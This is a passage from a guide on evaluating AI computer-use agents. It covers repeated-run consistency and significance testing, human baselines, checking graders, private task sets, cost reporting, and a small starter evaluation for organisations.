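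*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for consistency. It counts a task as consistently solved only if every repeated run succeeds, and compares two settings with McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose status differs between them. Suppose a new prompt makes an agent consistent on eight more tasks but inconsistent on two it used to solve every time. If the prompt made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in nine, so a net gain of six tasks would be encouraging but not yet convincing.

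Evaluators need many more runs to establish very high reliability. An agent that fails 1% of the time still has about a 5% chance of completing 300 independent runs without a failure. Three successes in a row may justify more testing, but they can't show that an agent is ready to work unsupervised.

### People, graders and hidden tasks

Evaluators should also compare an agent's 50% with a human success rate. They could have two skilled people attempt each errand with the same files, rules and grader, and record their times as METR does. If the people complete 17 of 20 attempts, the agent's score should be compared with 85%. Their failures may also reveal an unfair criterion. It would be best to use the staff who will hand over the work, because newcomers take several times as long as people who know a project.

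Evaluators should check the grader before trusting any of these numbers. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist covers this in detail, but two quick tests find some of the worst faults. An agent that does nothing should fail every task, and a correct solution written by a person should pass. People should also review a sample of both passes and failures without seeing the grader's verdicts. Reviewing only the failures would find good work that the grader rejected but miss bad work that it accepted.

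Some tasks should stay private to limit contamination. ShellBench plans to release 20 of its 100 tasks, and Kelly and colleagues released about a fifth of their prompts. Releasing a sample lets outsiders see what the tasks are like. Private tasks are harder for others to criticise, so this works only if the public ones are typical.

The published result should name the exact model, harness version, effort level, limits and cost. In ShellBench, a run with GPT-6 Astra cost an estimated $1.94 in the OpenClaw harness, about three times the estimated $0.60 in Pi, although its pass rate was slightly higher in Pi.

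### What a small evaluator should do first

Measuring performance this way can be expensive. ShellBench's 53,100 runs would have cost about $20,000 in tokens at its estimated prices, not including grading. People also had to build and review the tasks, and for longer tasks this work can easily cost more than running the model. In the constructed example, 20 one-hour human attempts would take half a working week.

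In their guidance, NIST and the International Network treat automated benchmarks as practical for evaluators with limited means or experience. Exams, or a cheap proxy such as PACE, are a reasonable way to compare many models and shorten a list of candidates. But an organisation that wants AI to take over one kind of work can learn more from a small test of that work.

An organization could begin with 20 varied tasks that its staff have already completed and run each one three times from start to finish in the harness it plans to use. At ShellBench's average prices, those 60 runs would cost about $11 with GPT-6.1 Sol or $66 with GPT-6 Astra, though longer tasks would cost more. Somebody who knows the work should read every failure and some of the successes.

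How often the agent completes a task determines what to test next. If it fails every time, the evaluator should test the parts of the task separately, because one missing skill may be responsible. If the results are mixed, she should look for the first error and see whether an added check catches it. If the agent succeeds every time, she should try new variants and longer versions to find where it starts to fail.
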